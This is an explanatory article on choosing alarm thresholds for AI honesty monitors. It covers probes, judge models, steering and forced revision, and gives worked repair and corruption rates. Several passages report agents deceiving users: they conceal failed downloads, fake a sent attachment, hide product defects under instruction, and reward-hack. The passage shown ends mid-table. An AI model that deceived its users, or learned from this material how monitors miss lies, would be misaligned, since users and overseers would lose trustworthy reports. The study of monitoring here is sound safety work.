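# Setting thresholds for AI honesty monitors whose false alarms damage honest answers

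## What is an honesty monitor, and how can its false alarm spoil an honest answer?

An honesty monitor scores a language model's output, or the internal state behind it, for how likely the model is to be lying. An operator sets a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and chooses an intervention for the alarm to trigger, such as having a person read the output or having software block or alter it. Every alarm system sometimes raises false alarms, which usually only waste someone's time. But some of the interventions that researchers now try on language models change the answer itself, so a false alarm can replace a true statement with a false one.

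This happened in an October 2026 experiment in which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave impossible tasks to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to download a document from the internet and analyse it, but the agent has no download tool. The task types come from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which counts an agent as honest if it plainly reports the download error, and as deceptive if it doesn't mention the failure and carries on as if the file had arrived. Before the agent had committed itself either way, a detector read the model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text) and computed a score from them. If the score reached the threshold, the software steered the model by adding to its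 activations a vector that points from typical deceptive runs towards typical honest ones.

Overall, this reduced deception. But the detector also flagged 48 runs that ended honestly without steering. Steering left 35 of them honest but made the other 13 deceptive. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers ran the model at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words.

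### Lies and honest mistakes

A lie here means a statement that a model presents as true although the evidence shows the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, use nearly the same definition and note that the everyday meaning also includes an intent to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty under pressure, includes that intent in its definition and treats inaccuracy, which means believing something false, as a separate fault. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is wrong but honest. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also go by what the model believes, so a statement they call a knowing falsehood can be objectively true if the model believed it was false.

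Whether an answer is honest therefore depends on what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain the fact, such as in a tool result that the model has just received. The model may give one answer under pressure or an incentive and the opposite answer once the experimenters remove it. Or the model's training may be known to have instilled the belief. The failed download is an easy case because the error message is in the log. In other cases, there is nothing in the text to check. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where the denial is true for one and a lie for the other.

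A monitor for mistakes checks whether a statement is true, while a monitor for lies checks whether the model believes it, so a lie monitor does not flag a false statement that the model sincerely believes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) says that its detector measures whether the model believes it is being honest. Task success is an even worse measure of honesty than accuracy. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to forward a return-label email whose attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user it was unreadable, but scored lower on task completion than another that wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that the printable label was on its way.

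A model can also deceive without lying. If a user asks what a hippopotamus eats, the model may answer that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which is roughly true but misleadingly implies that hippos are predators. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested detectors trained on isolated true and false statements and found that they caught such answers less often than lies.

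Detectors can also fire on false statements that nobody is supposed to believe. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of loose evidence in misalignment research, tested existing detectors on sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, a model playing a medieval peasant and a model translating someone else's deceptive line. The detectors often fired. These are false alarms by the definition above, so an operator whose users write fiction should expect many of them.

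Even experts have trouble deciding which outputs are lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used automatic rules to collect candidate lies, then had a stronger model review them with full information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, go further and argue that there may sometimes be no determinate answer to what a current model believes or intends. These doubts apply to any error rate for a monitor, because measuring it requires deciding which outputs were lies.

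### Kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The simplest is a logistic regression on a single layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a larger probe that combines many layers and many words of text. A similar detector in the download experiment measures whether a run's activations are closer to a stored pool of honest runs or to a pool of deceptive ones. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

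Other monitors put follow-up questions to the model after it has answered. One method is to ask directly ("did you lie in the last message?"). Another is to ask fifty unrelated yes/no questions and use a classifier to look for a pattern in the probabilities of the replies. Cooney and colleagues tested the second method and a hybrid of the first, in which a probe reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no. The score then doesn't have to depend on the model answering truthfully.

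A second model can also read the transcript and judge it. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro rate, from 0 to 10, how confident it was that the model had lied. The judgment depends heavily on the judge's instructions and on whether it sees the model's written reasoning or only the answer. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes ordinary errors and deceptive plans that the model considered but rejected. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that saw only the answer would have missed 55% of the cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced it.

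Each of these monitors produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for their probes so that 1% of answers to everyday requests would trigger an alarm, and set the judge's at 8 by rule of thumb. Both choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but neither depends on what happens to an output after the alarm.

### What a false alarm costs

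Logging is the mildest intervention. Software records the score, and the user receives the same answer as before. Human review also takes somebody's time. OpenAI uses it for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, a monitor analyzes the agents' actions and reasoning after a session ends and passes suspicious cases to people. AI News reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs in five months, many of them deliberately provoked by OpenAI's own testers. A false alarm in this system takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't change the agent's output. A warning label doesn't change the answer either, but it can make the reader distrust an honest one.

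When a monitor blocks an honest answer by mistake, the user loses the answer but isn't given a false one, and can at least see that something is missing. AI News reports that OpenAI plans to move towards blocking in real time, with the monitor evaluating actions before the agent carries them out.

Steering, forced revision and regeneration belong in a class of their own because they produce a different answer. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations during generation:

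h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation, v the average difference between honest and deceptive runs, and α the strength of the push. The formula doesn't depend on whether a particular run was honest, so a wrongly flagged run gets the same push as a deceptive one. Li and colleagues leave open why the push turned 13 honest runs deceptive. They found that a stronger push cut deception further but produced more unusable output. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports that misfired steering also harmed a speech model. When a vector meant for moments of interruption was injected at random times, the quality of the model's responses fell gradually as the false triggers became more frequent.

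Forced revision makes the model reconsider its answer, often with no new information. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked how a second pass changes right and wrong answers in 29 models. Llama-3.1-8B improved greatly on school mathematics, yet revision overturned 19% of the answers it had first got right. The study measured correctness, not honesty, so applying this result to honesty monitors is an inference, but it seems fair because a model told to reconsider can drop a sound answer whatever the reason for the instruction. Regeneration, which discards the answer and draws a new one, carries a similar risk because the new answer may be a lie.

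The user is worst off in this last class, because a falsified answer looks like any other. If the operator advertises the monitor, the answer may even look as if it has passed inspection.

### Counting the outcomes

A yes-or-no monitor has four possible outcomes for each output. It can flag a lie (a true positive), miss a lie (a false negative), flag an honest output (a false positive, or false alarm), or let an honest output pass (a true negative). Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are lies. The share of outputs that are lies, here 10%, is the prevalence, or base rate. The table gives invented but plausible counts for one monitor at three thresholds, on a score from 0 to 1.

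| Threshold | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Honest outputs flagged | Honest outputs passed | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 9 | 891 | 40% | 1% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 855 | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 90% | 20% | 33% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the monitor flags, which is 70 out of 100 in the middle row. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest outputs that it flags, 45 out of 900. Each threshold has its own pair of rates, called its operating point. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged outputs that are lies, 70 out of 115. It is easy to confuse with the TPR, but it changes with prevalence and the TPR does not. The bottom row is close to the real detector in the download experiment, which flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs and 48 of 250 honest ones. Its PPV in that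 test was 82%, because the researchers had made half of the runs deceptive. If one output in ten were a lie, the same two rates would give a PPV of 33%.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest output. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If we connect the table's three points with straight lines and extend them to the two corners where nothing or everything gets flagged, the area underneath is 0.90.

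Researchers like the AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold. But an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly there. Zhang and colleagues report a probe for outright false claims with an AUROC of 0.979. Of the 37 runs that contained such claims, it caught 19% at a 1% FPR, 57% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Those FPRs are per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a run is higher. Performance also depends on the mix of lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes two detectors with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98, measured mostly on lies that models were instructed to tell. At the threshold in use, they flagged 9% and 2% of the lies that models told unprompted.

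Lowering the threshold in the table from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 50 more lies and sends 171 more honest outputs to the intervention. If the intervention is logging, this adds 171 lines to a file. If it is steering, about 46 of those honest outputs would turn deceptive, assuming steering does harm as often as it did in the download experiment (13 times in 48).

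## How often do interventions repair a lie, and how often do they damage an honest answer?

The repair rate is the share of flagged lies that an intervention turns into honest outputs. The corruption rate is the share of flagged honest outputs that it makes false, dishonest or unusable. To measure both, researchers run the same tasks with and without the intervention and compare the outcomes task by task. Comparing only totals would hide the damage, because a net gain of ten honest outputs could mean that the intervention repaired ten lies and damaged no honest answers, or that it repaired a hundred and damaged ninety.

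Most of the evidence about lies comes from steering. Studies of forced revision and rollback have mostly measured ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems, where an answer key shows whether a change improved the answer.

### The download experiment in full

The download experiment of Li and colleagues gives both rates for lies. It used one model, Qwen3-14B, and the detector flagged 264 of the 500 runs. Once a run was flagged, the software added the steering vector at every layer for the rest of the run and left the text already written unchanged.

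| Outcome without steering | Flagged and steered | Ended honest | Ended deceptive | Ended invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 (56%) | 88 (41%) | 7 (3%) |
| Honest | 48 | 35 (73%) | 13 (27%) | 0 |

The repair rate was therefore 56% and the corruption rate 27%. The paper's introduction gives the repair rate, but readers have to calculate the corruption rate from the number of honest runs that stayed honest. The 202 honest runs that the detector did not flag, the 35 that stayed honest after steering and the 121 repaired runs add up to 358 of 500, which matches the reported honesty rate of 71.6%.

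That is about nine repairs for each corruption, but the ratio depends on the researchers' decision to make half of the runs deceptive. Steering repaired flagged lies at only about twice the rate at which it spoiled flagged honest runs. An operator can use these two rates and the detector's error rates to calculate how common lies must be before steering does more good than harm.

The corruption rate was measured on 48 runs, so a true rate from about 17% to 41% would fit the data. It was also measured at only one threshold. Flagged honest runs are unusual because their activations resemble those of deceptive runs, and in some of them the model may have been close to deceiving anyway. If so, a lower threshold would also flag honest runs that are harder to corrupt, and the corruption rate would fall as the FPR rose. Li and colleagues did not test this.

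### How hard to push

The counts above come from a steering strength of α = 2.0, where the overall honesty rate and the repair rate both peaked. At 2.5, deception fell further, but honesty fell too because more runs ended in invalid output. An operator who tracked only the deception rate would have picked 2.5, the worse setting. The researchers seem to have compared strengths on the same 500 runs they used for the final counts, so the 56% is probably a little high.

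In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover put four models in 48 scenarios that tempted them to deceive, such as acting as a sales assistant for a product with a defect, and built a steering vector from the lies they chose to tell. When a further instruction ordered the models to hide the problem, they were honest at most 7% of the time. Steering raised this to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. With a written request for honesty instead, they were honest at most 11% of the time.

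For the smallest of the four models, the best strength was 1.2. At 2.0, its output became repeated phrases about needing to cover something up. The two studies measure strength on different scales. The choice of layer also mattered. Glover could detect deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but could restore honesty by steering in only 3 to 9 of them.

Even at the best steering strength, a repaired answer can be inaccurate. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The model praised the battery without steering, but with steering it told the customer that the battery degrades completely and can't be fixed. The customer is better off with the second reply, but it overstates the defect, and the grader still scored it as 0% deceptive. The results also give no corruption rate, because every prompt in this test pushed the model to lie and there were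 almost no honest answers to damage.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found less encouraging results for strong steering. It steered a model along a deception direction on role-play prompts unlike those used to find the direction. A judge model rated the output's coherence at 6.25 without steering, and at 2.96 and 4.12 under the strongest steering each way. The strongest steering away from deception also raised the judge's score for deceptive behaviour from 6.71 to 7.96.

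The effect can vary by situation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), researchers steered a model away from reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and counted its lies in six stories, running each one 20 times at every steering strength. At the strongest setting, the total fell from 40 lies to 32 in 120 runs, but lies became rarer in only four of the stories. In a story about a résumé, they rose from 14 to 18 of the 20 runs. With so few runs this may be chance, but an average across situations can hide harm in one of them.

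### Side effects on true statements

Steering can also suppress honest behaviour that resembles the behaviour it targets. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. The test presented the two sides of each topic separately, for example with one user who thinks the Earth is flat and another who thinks it is round. On matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, the unsteered model usually agreed with both sides.

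Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with correct statements by 14% to 20%, depending on the analysis, so the model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. A test that used only false statements would have missed this second drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering.

Doubling the intervention's strength from 1 to 2 cut sycophantic agreement from 33% to 9%, but also cut agreement with correct statements from 78% to 72%. At a strength of 4, about a third of the answers were unusable.

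Buchan built the vector in the usual way, by subtracting the average activations for agreement from those for disagreement. The model's activations differ between flattering and factual agreement, but the vector overlaps equally with both, so it pushes against both. An honesty vector built the same way will also contain any other differences between the honest and deceptive examples. In the download experiment, one such difference is that honest agents report a failure.

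This suggests another kind of damage, in which a steered agent reports a failure that never happened, though it doesn't explain why 13 honest runs turned deceptive. Li and colleagues could not have observed such false reports, because all five of their task types contain an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and admitting the problem is always the honest response. Deployed agents also do many tasks they can complete, and the corruption rate on those may be quite different.

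Evaluations of steering rarely check whether it damages behaviour closely related to its target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, reviewed 12 steering methods and benchmarks. Most of the evaluations checked only whether the text stayed fluent or whether scores on general tests held up. Two checked closely related behaviour, and none checked whether that behaviour survived adversarial prompts.

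Goyal and Daumé then steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a difference-of-averages vector lowered its safety score on openly harmful requests only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93. On the same requests with a jailbreak added (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards), steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27. A developer's report that steering preserved a model's general performance is therefore weak evidence of a low corruption rate.

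### Forced revision

Zhang tested revision in 29 models on three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. These correspond to the repair and corruption rates, except that they concern mistakes rather than lies, and every answer was revised without a monitor selecting which ones.

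If A is the share of answers that were right at first, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The table applies this to four of the study's results.

| Model and benchmark | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 122 of 349 (35%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) | −1.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 96 of 463 (21%) | 40 of 2,807 (1%) | +1.7 points |
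| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 130 of 270 (48%) | 44 of 1,049 (4%) | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 44 of 230 (19%) | +25.5 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one overturned a much smaller share of its right answers, yet it lost accuracy while the smaller one gained a great deal. The larger model was right 89% of the time before the intervention, so it had many more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to fix. At that level, one extra percentage point on the harm rate cancels about eight on the recovery rate. OLMo fixed fewer mistakes than Llama-3.1-70B on the same benchmark but had a better net result because it rarely overturned a right answer. If most of a model's flagged outputs are honest, a gentler intervention may do more good than a more powerful one.

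Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The results were worst on BoolQ, where every model initially got more than three quarters of its answers right and 20 of 28 models lost accuracy after revision. The largest drop was Devstral-2's, from 91% to 30%. Formatting may explain some of that drop, since Zhang generally scores unreadable answers as wrong, but an unreadable answer is still a damaged answer for the user.

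The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ questions. Two urged the model to keep its answer, two urged it to switch, and a neutral one asked for a quick check. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Making the instruction to switch more forceful added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

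In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) asked six models "Are you sure?" after each of 20 correct answers to questions about cause and effect. Four models kept all 20 answers, GPT-4 Turbo dropped one and GPT-5.2 dropped four. In a later run with about 49 correct answers per model, GPT-5.2 dropped none and GPT-4 Turbo dropped three. Chang and Geng warn against comparing the two runs because OpenAI may have changed the model behind the GPT-5.2 name in between. With samples this small, the result for any one model is only a rough guide.

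The later run also compared different challenges, and the differences between them are too large to be chance. When the researchers told the models that they had answered incorrectly, both models abandoned about 30% of their right answers. When a second model criticised the reasoning without asserting that the answer was wrong, neither abandoned any right answers. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 56% of its wrong answers after this critique, about the same as after "Are you sure?" (54%), and 82% after being told it was wrong.

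If a system responds to an honesty monitor's alarm by telling the model "you lied, try again", it uses the kind of accusatory wording that did the most damage in this test. Asking the model to check its answer against the evidence, without mentioning the alarm, would probably spoil fewer honest answers, but it might also repair fewer lies.

Revising only some answers can help. Zhang trained classifiers, called gates, that use signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. When Qwen2.5-7B revised all its BoolQ answers, its accuracy fell from 81% to 72%. With a gate, it rose to 86%. But a gate can also block useful revisions. When Qwen3-Coder-30B revised all its Corr2Cause answers, its accuracy rose from 56% to 84%, but with a gate it stayed at 56%. Zhang calls these comparisons exploratory because the surviving records don't show that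 all the gates were tested on new questions.

### Rollback and regeneration

Rollback undoes part of an output and has the model continue from an earlier point. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) monitored Llama-3-8B's activations while it solved maths problems. If the activations sharply reversed direction from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next, and the model was also uncertain what to write, the software discarded the latest token, added a steering vector and had the model try again. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 44.0%.

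The method achieved this even though, on 200 test problems, its monitor flagged 22% of those the model would have solved (the false positive rate) and only 27% of those it would have got wrong. At face value, this is hardly better than flagging problems at random. The figures are probably rough, because the paper also reports that 62% of problems triggered at least one rollback, which is more than those rates would produce.

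The false alarms were tolerable mainly because the model got 71% of the problems wrong without help. It would have failed about 78% of the flagged problems, so there was seldom a right answer for the rollback to damage. An honesty monitor with the same error rates would do much worse on a model that rarely lies, because nearly all its alarms would be false.

Gupta and Kumar also found that a better detector can give a worse result. Activations at layer 14 predicted errors better than those at layer 16 (an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.65), but intervening at layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29%, almost the same as not intervening. The comparison somewhat disadvantages layer 14, because the researchers had fitted the steering vectors to layer 16. Of two simpler methods they tried, constant steering with no detector gained nothing, and asking the model to verify and correct its own steps lowered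 accuracy to 19.8%.

In one study, acting on an accurate monitor's predictions made agents perform worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. On questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 percentage points, and Qwen-3-8B lost between 2 and 7.

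Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds with Qwen-3-8B, and even at the best one the agent scored 54%, compared with 57% without intervention. At the monitor's usual threshold it scored 51%, and intervening equally often but at random moments gave 49%, so most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. Nearly all of the harm happened in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly and the interruption made it switch to a different approach.

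The same interventions helped slightly in a simulated household, where the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without intervention. Intervening turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. The success rate still rose by almost 5 percentage points because there were so few successes to lose, which also makes the 56% very uncertain. These rates cover all tasks, including those the monitor never flagged, so they are not directly comparable with the repair and corruption rates in the download experiment.

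A regenerated answer may be no better than the first. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied five models that changed their answers to maths and science questions after reviewing their own work or seeing other agents' answers. In all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The "detection" in the title means only that the answer changed, as no separate monitor was checking for errors.

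According to the paper, almost all of these were wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers, and fewer than 2% of changes overturned a right answer. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 22% of them, and about a third of the changes ended in a right answer. That should have raised its accuracy by about 7 points, but accuracy fell by 2. Unless unreadable answers explain the drop, GPT-4.1 must have overturned about one in seven of its right answers. This casts doubt on the claim that revision hardly ever damages a right answer, but not on the finding that most replacements are wrong.

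Keeping the original answer when a system regenerates it would limit the damage, because the system could go back to it. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail would gain 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain 7 to 11. Both figures assume a perfect judge, which no operator has.

### From mistakes to lies

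Corruption rates probably carry over from mistakes to lies, since a model asked to reconsider can abandon a sound answer in either case. Repair differs because a model that makes a mistake may not know the right answer, while a model that lies believes something other than what it said. This should make lies easier to repair, but whatever led the model to lie, such as an instruction, an incentive or a missing file, is usually still there on the second attempt. The little evidence on verbal requests is discouraging. The written appeal for honesty in Glover's scenarios rarely worked, although the model was also under a direct order to conceal. The 82% of mistakes that GPT-4 Turbo fixed when told it was wrong is therefore a poor guide to how many lies a forced revision would repair.

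If forced revision leads a model to abandon a correct answer, the model may come to believe the wrong answer that replaces it. That answer is false but honest, so a lie monitor is not designed to flag it. Running the monitor again on revised answers could catch new lies, but it would miss these errors.

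## How do prevalence and costs determine the threshold?

The best threshold depends on how common lies are, how often the intervention repairs or damages an output, and how much each result matters. The basic rule comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to tell radar signals from noise. The rule needs only a small change to cover interventions that alter the answer.

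### Deriving the rule

Let p be the prevalence of lies, r the repair rate and k the corruption rate. Let L be the value of repairing one lie, C the cost of corrupting one honest output, and I the cost of intervening once, such as computing time or a reviewer's time. L, C and I can be in any common unit.

Flagged lies make up a share p × TPR of all outputs. Each has a chance r of being repaired and costs I to treat, so intervening gains rL − I on average. Flagged honest outputs make up a share (1 − p) × FPR, and each costs kC + I on average. Outputs below the threshold stay as they were. Compared with never intervening, the net value per output is

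V = p × TPR × (rL − I) − (1 − p) × FPR × (kC + I)

*Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976) gives a similar formula for medical imaging, with an extra term for the cost of the scan. The equivalent here is the cost of running the monitor on every output. This cost is the same at every threshold, so it doesn't affect which threshold is best, but it can make the monitor not worth running.

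Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly. The TPR rises a little, which adds repairs, and the FPR rises a little, which adds corruptions. The change is worth making as long as the gain in TPR, divided by the gain in FPR, is greater than

best slope = (1 − p)(kC + I) / [p(rL − I)]

The gain in TPR divided by the gain in FPR is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at strict thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope drops to this value. If lies are rare or the intervention often does damage, this value is high and the threshold should be strict.

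Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the slope rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version assigns a fixed benefit or cost to each of the four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives). When the intervention can fail or backfire, those values depend on r and k.

The same rule can be written for a single output. If the chance that it is a lie is q, intervening gains q(rL − I) on average and loses (1 − q)(kC + I). The gain is larger when

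q > (kC + I) / (rL + kC)

Prevalence doesn't appear in this version because it is already part of q. The slope of the ROC curve at a given score equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among lies than among honest outputs. Multiplying that ratio by p/(1 − p), the odds of a lie before the score is known, gives the odds that an output with that score is a lie.

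The probability version works only if the monitor's probabilities are calibrated to the prevalence in deployment. Suppose researchers calibrate a probe on data in which half the outputs are lies, and the probe gives an output a 90% chance of being a lie. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so if only 2% of deployed outputs are lies, the real chance is about 16%.

### The steering experiment at a realistic prevalence

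In the download experiment of Li and colleagues, the TPR was 86.4%, the FPR 19.2%, the repair rate 56% and the corruption rate 27%. Suppose a repair does as much good as a corruption does harm (L = C) and steering has no other downside (I = 0). Steering is then worthwhile only if an output has at least a 33% chance of being a lie.

The detector and the steering together repair 48.4% of all lies (86.4% × 56%) and corrupt 5.2% of all honest outputs (19.2% × 27%). The break-even prevalence, at which repairs and corruptions cancel out, is therefore

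5.2 / (48.4 + 5.2) = 9.7%

Because the corruption rate comes from only 48 runs, the true break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

Now suppose that 2% of an agent's runs are deceptive, so that 10,000 runs include 200 deceptive ones and 9,800 honest ones. Steering would repair about 97 of the deceptive runs and corrupt about 510 of the honest ones, so the share of deceptive runs would roughly triple, from 2% to 6%. In the experiment, where half of the runs were deceptive, repairs outnumbered corruptions by about nine to one.

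A better TPR alone would not solve this. At 2% prevalence, corruptions outnumber repairs once this detector's FPR exceeds 3.6%. Even if it caught every lie, that limit would rise to only 4.2%.

Vasudev and colleagues use the same break-even condition for agents that fail at tasks. Intervention helps if the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d), where r is the share of all failures, flagged or not, that intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of all successes that it turns into failures. In their household pilot, the break-even point was about 82%, a little below the agent's failure rate of 89%, which fits the small gain they measured.

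### Moving the threshold

The threshold in the download experiment is too low for a prevalence of 2%. The table shows how much a stricter one could help across 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are lies. The calculation assumes that scores for lies and honest outputs are both normally distributed (bell-shaped) with the same spread, and that the monitor has an AUROC of 0.96, which puts the two average scores about 2.5 standard deviations apart. This monitor is better than Li and colleagues' (AUROC of about 0.90), but the calculation uses their repair and corruption rates.

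| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Repairs | Corruptions | Net value if L = C | Net value if L = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if L = C | 0.6% | 48% | 54 | 16 | +38 | +524 |
| Fixed at 1% FPR | 1.0% | 56% | 63 | 27 | +36 | +603 |
| Best if L = 10C | 5.6% | 81% | 91 | 150 | −59 | +760 |
| Youden point | 10.8% | 89% | 100 | 286 | −186 | +714 |

The Youden point is the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR. It is a common default because it requires no estimate of prevalence or costs. Here it catches 89% of lies but corrupts almost three honest outputs for every lie it repairs. The best threshold for equal costs misses more than half of the lies, but it leaves the fewest false or dishonest outputs overall.

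The Youden point implies a judgement about how bad a missed lie is relative to a false alarm, and that judgement changes with prevalence. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) proved that this holds only when half of the cases are positive. In general, the index treats a false negative as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false positive, where p is the prevalence. At 2% prevalence, that is 49 times as bad. With the steering rates, an operator who uses the Youden point is acting as if one repaired lie were worth about 24 corrupted answers, a ratio few operators would choose deliberately.

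If a repaired lie is worth ten corruptions, the best FPR rises from 0.6% to 5.6%. Corruptions then outnumber repairs, and the operator accepts this because each repair matters much more. Someone who disagrees with the ratio will see the same system as harmful, so an operator should state the ratio openly.

A threshold that is too loose does more harm than one that is too strict by the same factor. When L = C, a threshold strict enough to lower the FPR to 0.1%, about a sixth of the best value, still results in 30 repairs and 3 corruptions. A threshold loose enough to raise the FPR to 3.6%, six times the best value, results in 84 repairs and 96 corruptions. An operator who is unsure should therefore choose a threshold that is slightly too strict.

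Thresholds can be set incorrectly in practice. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published results of an earlier deception probe only by copying an apparent discrepancy between its paper and its code. The paper describes averaging the scores within each answer and then setting the threshold so that 1% of answers would trigger an alarm, but the code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores. The probe's developers had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, greatly altered how many lies it caught.

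The best threshold also depends on the quality of the monitor. With an AUROC of 0.90, the best threshold at 2% prevalence catches only 20% of lies and gives about 22 repairs and 11 corruptions per 10,000 outputs. At 0.1% prevalence, even the monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 should raise only about two alarms per 10,000 outputs, and would repair less than one lie on average. If its FPR were fixed at 1%, it would make about 3 repairs and 27 corruptions. That fixed rate works well at 2% prevalence, but does net harm when fewer than about 0.9% of outputs are lies.

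Real monitors may do worse than the normal model predicts, because at such strict thresholds performance depends on the few honest outputs with the highest scores. For the AgentDecept probe with an AUROC of 0.979, the model predicts a TPR of about 71% at a 1% FPR, but the measured TPR was 19%. An operator should therefore calculate the best threshold from the monitor's measured ROC curve. Measuring the curve at an FPR below 1% takes thousands of honest outputs.

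### A threshold for each intervention

The best threshold depends on r, k and I, so changing the intervention changes the threshold even if the monitor stays the same. The next table uses the same monitor (AUROC 0.96) and the same 2% prevalence, and weights repairs and corruptions equally. The steering rates come from Li and colleagues, and the revision rates come from Zhang, who measured mistakes rather than lies and revised every answer. The human review figures are invented. They assume that reviewers correct 90% of the lies they see and never damage an honest answer, and that each review costs 1% of the value of a repair.

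| Intervention | Repair rate | Corruption rate | Intervene if chance of a lie exceeds | Best FPR | TPR at that FPR | Repairs per 10,000 | Corruptions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Qwen3-14B | 56% | 27% | 33% | 0.6% | 48% | 54 | 16 |
| Revision, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 35% | 19% | 35% | 0.5% | 46% | 32 | 10 |
| Revision, Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | 35% | 5% | 13% | 2.0% | 66% | 46 | 11 |
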